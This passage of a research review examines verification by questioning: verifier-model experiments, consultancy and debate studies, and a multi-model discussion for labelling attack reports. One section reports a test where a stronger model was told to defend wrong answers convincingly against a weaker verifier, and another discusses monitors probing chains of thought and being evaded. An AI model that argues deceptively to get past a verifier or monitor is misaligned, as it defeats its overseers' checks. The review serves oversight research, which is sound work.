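Sedoc and colleagues conclude that their signal is useful because it tests whether an argument can be defended, not whether samples agree. They cite Reflexion, in which a model repeatedly criticises and revises its own answer. Reflexion marked 93% of answers as stable, and those were only 4.0 points more accurate than the rest. However, their version of Reflexion checks stability by comparing only two attempts. When all eight samples agreed, answers were 29.0 points more accurate than the rest, almost the same as the forced-challenge verifier's gap of 29.1. The overlap table supports the narrower claim that the verifier's approval adds information when the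 samples already agree.

Requiring both approval and full agreement gives 96.3% precision at 54% coverage and takes about 14 calls per question. Sedoc and colleagues didn't test whether agreement among 14 samples would do as well.

### What changed along with the questions

Comparing the single call with the separate verifier does not isolate the effect of questioning, because the change also replaced Sonnet with Haiku as the verifier, separated the two roles' histories and roughly tripled the number of calls. The change removed the single-call prompt's requirement for a challenge before any verdict, so the ordinary separate verifier could accept immediately.

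The forced-challenge version is a closer match for the single call. It accepted 13 wrong answers, compared with 20 for the single call, but it still used a different verifier model, made about six calls instead of one, and raised the limit on turns from six to twelve. The appendix lists another run, called "self-play", which apparently used Sonnet in both roles but in separate calls. Its coverage was 63.1% and its precision was 94.4%, which corresponds to a *d′* of about 1.6. That is the same as for Haiku in the appendix figures, so there is no sign that switching to a different model helped.

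Comparing the two separate-verifier versions doesn't isolate the effect of the forced challenge either. The stricter prompt also describes the questions as harder than doctoral qualifying exams, warns against accepting reasoning that merely sounds plausible, and requires high confidence before accepting. Those instructions could have made the verifier stricter even if it had asked no questions.

In the ordinary version, the verifier took an average of 1.7 turns, so at least 30% of exchanges must have ended on its first turn, before it asked any questions. Those verdicts are direct judgements of an argument that the respondent had already divided into sub-claims. Sedoc and colleagues did not run a condition in which Haiku read every argument but could not ask questions.

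They also suggest that dividing the argument into sub-claims helps by itself, because precision was still about 84% in the single-call version. But every condition used sub-claims, and 78.8% of all Sonnet's answers in the single-call version were right anyway.

Results from other models have similar problems. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the respondent, the gap widened from 6.6 to 17.3 points when GPT-5.5-pro replaced a small verifier, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to more persistent challenges. However, the GPT-5.5-pro version also allowed up to six attempts per question, each starting with a summary of the earlier failures. It averaged 14.3 verifier turns, more than a single attempt allows, so at least some questions needed retries. Retries give wrong answers more chances to pass. In the appendix, a run with retries accepted 18 wrong answers, compared with 7 in the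 ordinary run.

A checker can also achieve high precision by being extremely strict. GPT-5.4-mini, checking GPT-5.4's answers, accepted 15 of the 93 chemistry answers, and all 15 were right. Sedoc and colleagues take this as evidence that a smaller model can catch bad inferences without being an expert. GPT-5.4-mini had some ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, since it rejected all 36 wrong answers, but it also rejected 42 of the 57 right ones.

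All these results are based on scoring the final answer, so accepting a right answer with a bad argument counts as a success. The rate of accepting flawed reasoning could therefore differ considerably from the rate of accepting wrong answers shown in these tables.

### A verifier out of its depth

On Humanity's Last Exam, Sonnet's answers were correct less often when Haiku approved them, with a gap of −7.1 points. Zhang and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of −13.9 to +0.1. The evidence for a real reversal is therefore borderline, but the interval rules out a useful positive signal for this pair of models on these 513 questions.

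Zhang and colleagues also sort the verdicts by whether the respondent's *initial* answer was right, which is closer to asking whether a verifier accepts a fixed claim:

| Respondent and verifier | Wrong initial answers accepted unchanged | Right initial answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | 134 of 417 (32.1%) | 24 of 96 (25.0%) |
| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 110 of 298 (36.9%) | 158 of 215 (73.5%) |

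Haiku accepted a smaller share of wrong answers than Gemini did, but it also failed to accept three quarters of the right answers. Comparing only false acceptance rates would make Haiku look like the better verifier. The two pairs use different models in both roles, so the table doesn't show how much of the difference in results comes from the verifier.

A third pair, Opus 4.6 with Sonnet 4.6 as verifier, had a reported gap of +4.3 points. Zhang and colleagues leave this figure out because the records for that pair don't show whether the respondent changed its answers. The gap also varies by subject. For GPT-5.5 and Gemini, it was +49.1 points in mathematics but −24.3 in engineering, which had only 25 questions.

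Calculating the gap requires knowing which answers were right, so its collapse can't serve as a warning sign for users who lack that knowledge, although Sedoc and colleagues say it can. A user who sees only Haiku's verdicts can't tell that they are uninformative. It is therefore worth testing a verifier on labelled questions of the same kind and difficulty before relying on it.

### Deliberately wrong defences

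Zhang and colleagues also tested a dishonest respondent. They gave Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each of the 198 GPQA questions and instructed it to defend a wrong one. In a second version, they also told Sonnet that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed it to keep up a convincing defence. Haiku 4.5 was the verifier in both versions and was not told about the instructions.

Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 exchanges (6.1%) in the basic version and 18 (9.1%) in the strategic one. The difference could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.307 by McNemar's test). Four exchanges, three of them in the basic version, failed because Sonnet's replies were not in the required format, and the researchers counted these as rejections. In all 30 acceptances, Sonnet had defended the same wrong answer throughout.

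These apparently low rates need to be compared with the results for sound claims. In the honest runs with these models, Haiku did not accept 50 of 151 correct initial answers (33%) without a change. It clearly distinguished true claims from false ones, but it was also a strict verifier.

Haiku accepted 7 of the 47 wrong answers that Sonnet gave honestly (14.9%), a higher rate than in either deception test. Similarly, when GPT-3 was cross-examined, requested falsehoods were often easier to catch than natural mistakes. But Sonnet's honest mistakes were on questions it found hard, while the deceptive defences covered all 198 questions, including many that Haiku could probably answer alone. Comparing the two kinds of error on the same 47 questions would be fairer.

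The tests also don't show that the challenges exposed the deception, because Zhang and colleagues did not test whether Haiku would have rejected most of the wrong defences after one reading. They caution that their error bounds need a limit that holds for every possible respondent, which tests of two styles of deception can't establish.

### Judges who question one adviser

In an older line of experiments, a judge also questions someone who may be defending a false claim. In this setup, called *consultancy*, a single adviser argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and the judge asks questions before choosing an answer. Researchers introduced it as a baseline for debate, in which two advisers defend opposing answers. Consultancy is an unusually hostile setting for questioning, because half the advisers are trying to mislead the judge.

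In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) asked judges questions about science-fiction stories they had not read. Advisers had the story and could show the judges short, verified quotations from it. With human advisers, many of them competitive debaters, judges chose the right answer in 74% of consultancies and 84% of debates. Judges could continue for as long as they liked, with a small deduction from their score, and consultancies averaged four rounds.

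When a human adviser defended a wrong answer, the judge accepted it 40% of the time. GPT-4's arguments for wrong answers were much less convincing, and judges accepted those answers only 13% of the time, but they also rejected 26% of its right answers. Questioning therefore exposed wrong answers more reliably when the adviser was bad at defending them.

In human consultancies, judges most often reached a wrong verdict because they failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest adviser, which happened in 52% of wrong verdicts. Some judges did get it through careful questioning, but they had to think of the right question themselves, whereas in a debate the opponent can quote the passage.

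Judges also became more confident than their accuracy justified. They had to state a probability for each answer, and the scoring rule gave −1 for an immediate guess of 50%. Human debates averaged −0.89 and human consultancies −1.24, so judges in consultancies would on average have scored better by guessing 50% immediately. The penalty for extra rounds explains only part of their low score.

Khan and colleagues used similar stories with newer models as advisers and added judges who received no help at all:

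| Judge | No adviser | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Language models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Consultancy raised people's scores by 18 points and models' scores by only six. Some of the gain came from the adviser's quotations, because judges without an adviser saw none of the story. The gain therefore doesn't show how much the questions helped.

Debate beat consultancy whether or not the debate judge could ask questions, even though consultancy judges always could. Debate's advantage therefore can't come from letting the judge ask questions. It more likely comes from an opponent who knows the story and has a reason to expose false claims.

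Khan and colleagues then made the advisers more persuasive by choosing the most convincing of several drafts. Judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate in consultancies, because the advisers' persuasiveness increased more for wrong answers than for right ones. An experiment with a weak or naive respondent may therefore overstate how well questioning will work with a better one.

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. The judges were language models, mostly weaker than the advisers. Debate beat consultancy on every task. On tasks where the judge could see everything the advisers could, debate had little or no advantage over the judge answering alone. Since consultancy did worse than debate, questioning a single adviser can't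 have helped much on those tasks and may have hurt. Changing the number of turns made little difference.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is an easy baseline to beat because the adviser has a 50% chance of being dishonest. They therefore ran another version in which the adviser chose which answer to defend. This is closer to ordinary use, where a model defends its own answer. The judges were equally convinced whether the adviser had chosen the right or the wrong answer. When an opponent argued for the other answer, the judges followed the adviser's choice slightly less often if it was right and much less often if it was wrong.

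These experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so their accuracy figures are dated. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a follow-up with human judges, found that debate also led to more accurate judgements than consultancy on claims about COVID-19, both among people with mainstream views and among sceptics. Among mainstream judges who began and ended with a wrong answer, confidence rose by 20.0% after consultancy and 9.9% after debate.

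Researchers have also considered questioning as a way to monitor models that carry out tasks on their own. A monitor is usually a model that reads another model's chain of thought and looks for signs of misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (July 2025) suggested future work on letting monitors interrogate the model, and recommended testing monitors against people or models that are trying to evade them. The consultancy results suggest that such tests are particularly important for questioning, because the respondent's skill at deception made a large difference.

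### One verdict or a structured discussion

Questioning can also correct a verifier that rejects too much. In *ARBITRA*, Jin and Shin (2026) studied this kind of error using a system that reads reports on computer attacks and lists the techniques the attackers used, as defined in the public catalogue ATT&CK. Three models propose techniques independently. The system accepts any that all three propose and opens a discussion about each of the others.

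In the discussion, the models write arguments for and against the claim that the report describes the technique, and can attack each other's arguments. Another model arranges these into an argument graph and gives each argument a starting strength. The claim starts at 0.5. Supporting arguments raise its strength and attacks lower it, but an attack counts for less if it has been weakened. The system accepts the technique if the claim's final strength is at least 0.5.

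For example, one model objected that a report contained no evidence of a technique for loading malicious code through a legitimate program. Another model countered by citing the relevant evidence. This weakened the objection, and the technique passed with a score of 0.912. If a single verifier had made the same false objection, no other model would have been there to correct it.

Jin and Shin tested this by keeping the proposed techniques fixed and replacing the discussion with one model call per disputed technique. The results below are for TRAM2, a test set of 31 reports. Recall is the share of the techniques in a report that the system lists:

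| How the system settles disputed techniques | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion among three fine-tuned models | 0.722 | 0.635 | 0.649 |
| One call to GPT-4o-mini | 0.714 | 0.460 | 0.540 |
| One call to a fine-tuned model | 0.720 | 0.422 | 0.503 |

Precision hardly changed with a single verdict, but recall was much lower because the single verifiers rejected many techniques that the reports did describe. The best of the six single verifiers, GPT-4.1-mini, had an F1 of 0.573.

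The discussion's advantage depended on fine-tuning. Jin and Shin had trained its models further on examples that explained which passages supported each technique. With ordinary models, the discussion scored slightly lower than a single call, at 0.327 against 0.337. On a second set of reports, the discussion with fine-tuned models beat GPT-4o-mini by 3.8 points of F1, but recall was nearly identical, so the excessive rejection appeared clearly on only one of the two sets.

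The comparison doesn't control for computation, since a discussion needs several calls for each disputed technique and a single verdict needs one. Taking several independent verdicts per technique or lowering the single verifier's threshold might have recovered some of the missing techniques, though a lower threshold would probably have reduced precision somewhat. The task also differs from checking reasoning, because the models discuss whether a report supports a label, and no verifier questions the author of an argument.

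### Contrasts tested and not tested

None of these experiments runs direct judgement, one-shot extraction and multi-turn questioning on the same reasoning chains. Zhang and colleagues propose a study with people that would come closer. Participants would have the same total time to check a claim in one of three ways: reviewing it all at once, making small checks using evidence in a fixed index, or making the same small checks using evidence supplied on request. Comparing the first two would show the effect of dividing up the work, and comparing the last two would show the effect of being able to request evidence.

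The table sets out how close the existing experiments come to each contrast:

| Contrast | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Questioning against one call | Sedoc and colleagues | The verifier model, the prompt and the number of calls also changed |
| Questioning against repeated sampling | Sedoc and colleagues | The methods used three to six calls against eight |
| Questioning against reading the same argument once | None of these | The whole contrast |
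| Questioning against a judge with no argument to read | Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | The adviser supplied arguments and sometimes evidence as well as replies |
| One adviser against two opponents | Michael and colleagues; Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues | The judges chose between answers and did not assess reasoning |
| Asking questions against reading a finished exchange | Khan and colleagues, for debates | The transcripts differed, and there were two advisers |
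| Structured discussion against a single verdict | Jin and Shin | Computation was unequal, and the task was labelling reports |
| Honest mistakes against deliberate deception | Zhang and colleagues | The questions differed |
| Questioning against one-shot extraction | None of these | The whole contrast |
| Adaptive questions against fixed ones | None of these; Cohen and colleagues tested follow-ups on single facts | The effect on chains of reasoning |
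| Critical questions against neutral ones of equal length | None of these | The whole contrast |
| False acceptance of flawed chains with right answers | None of these | Every experiment scored answers or labels |
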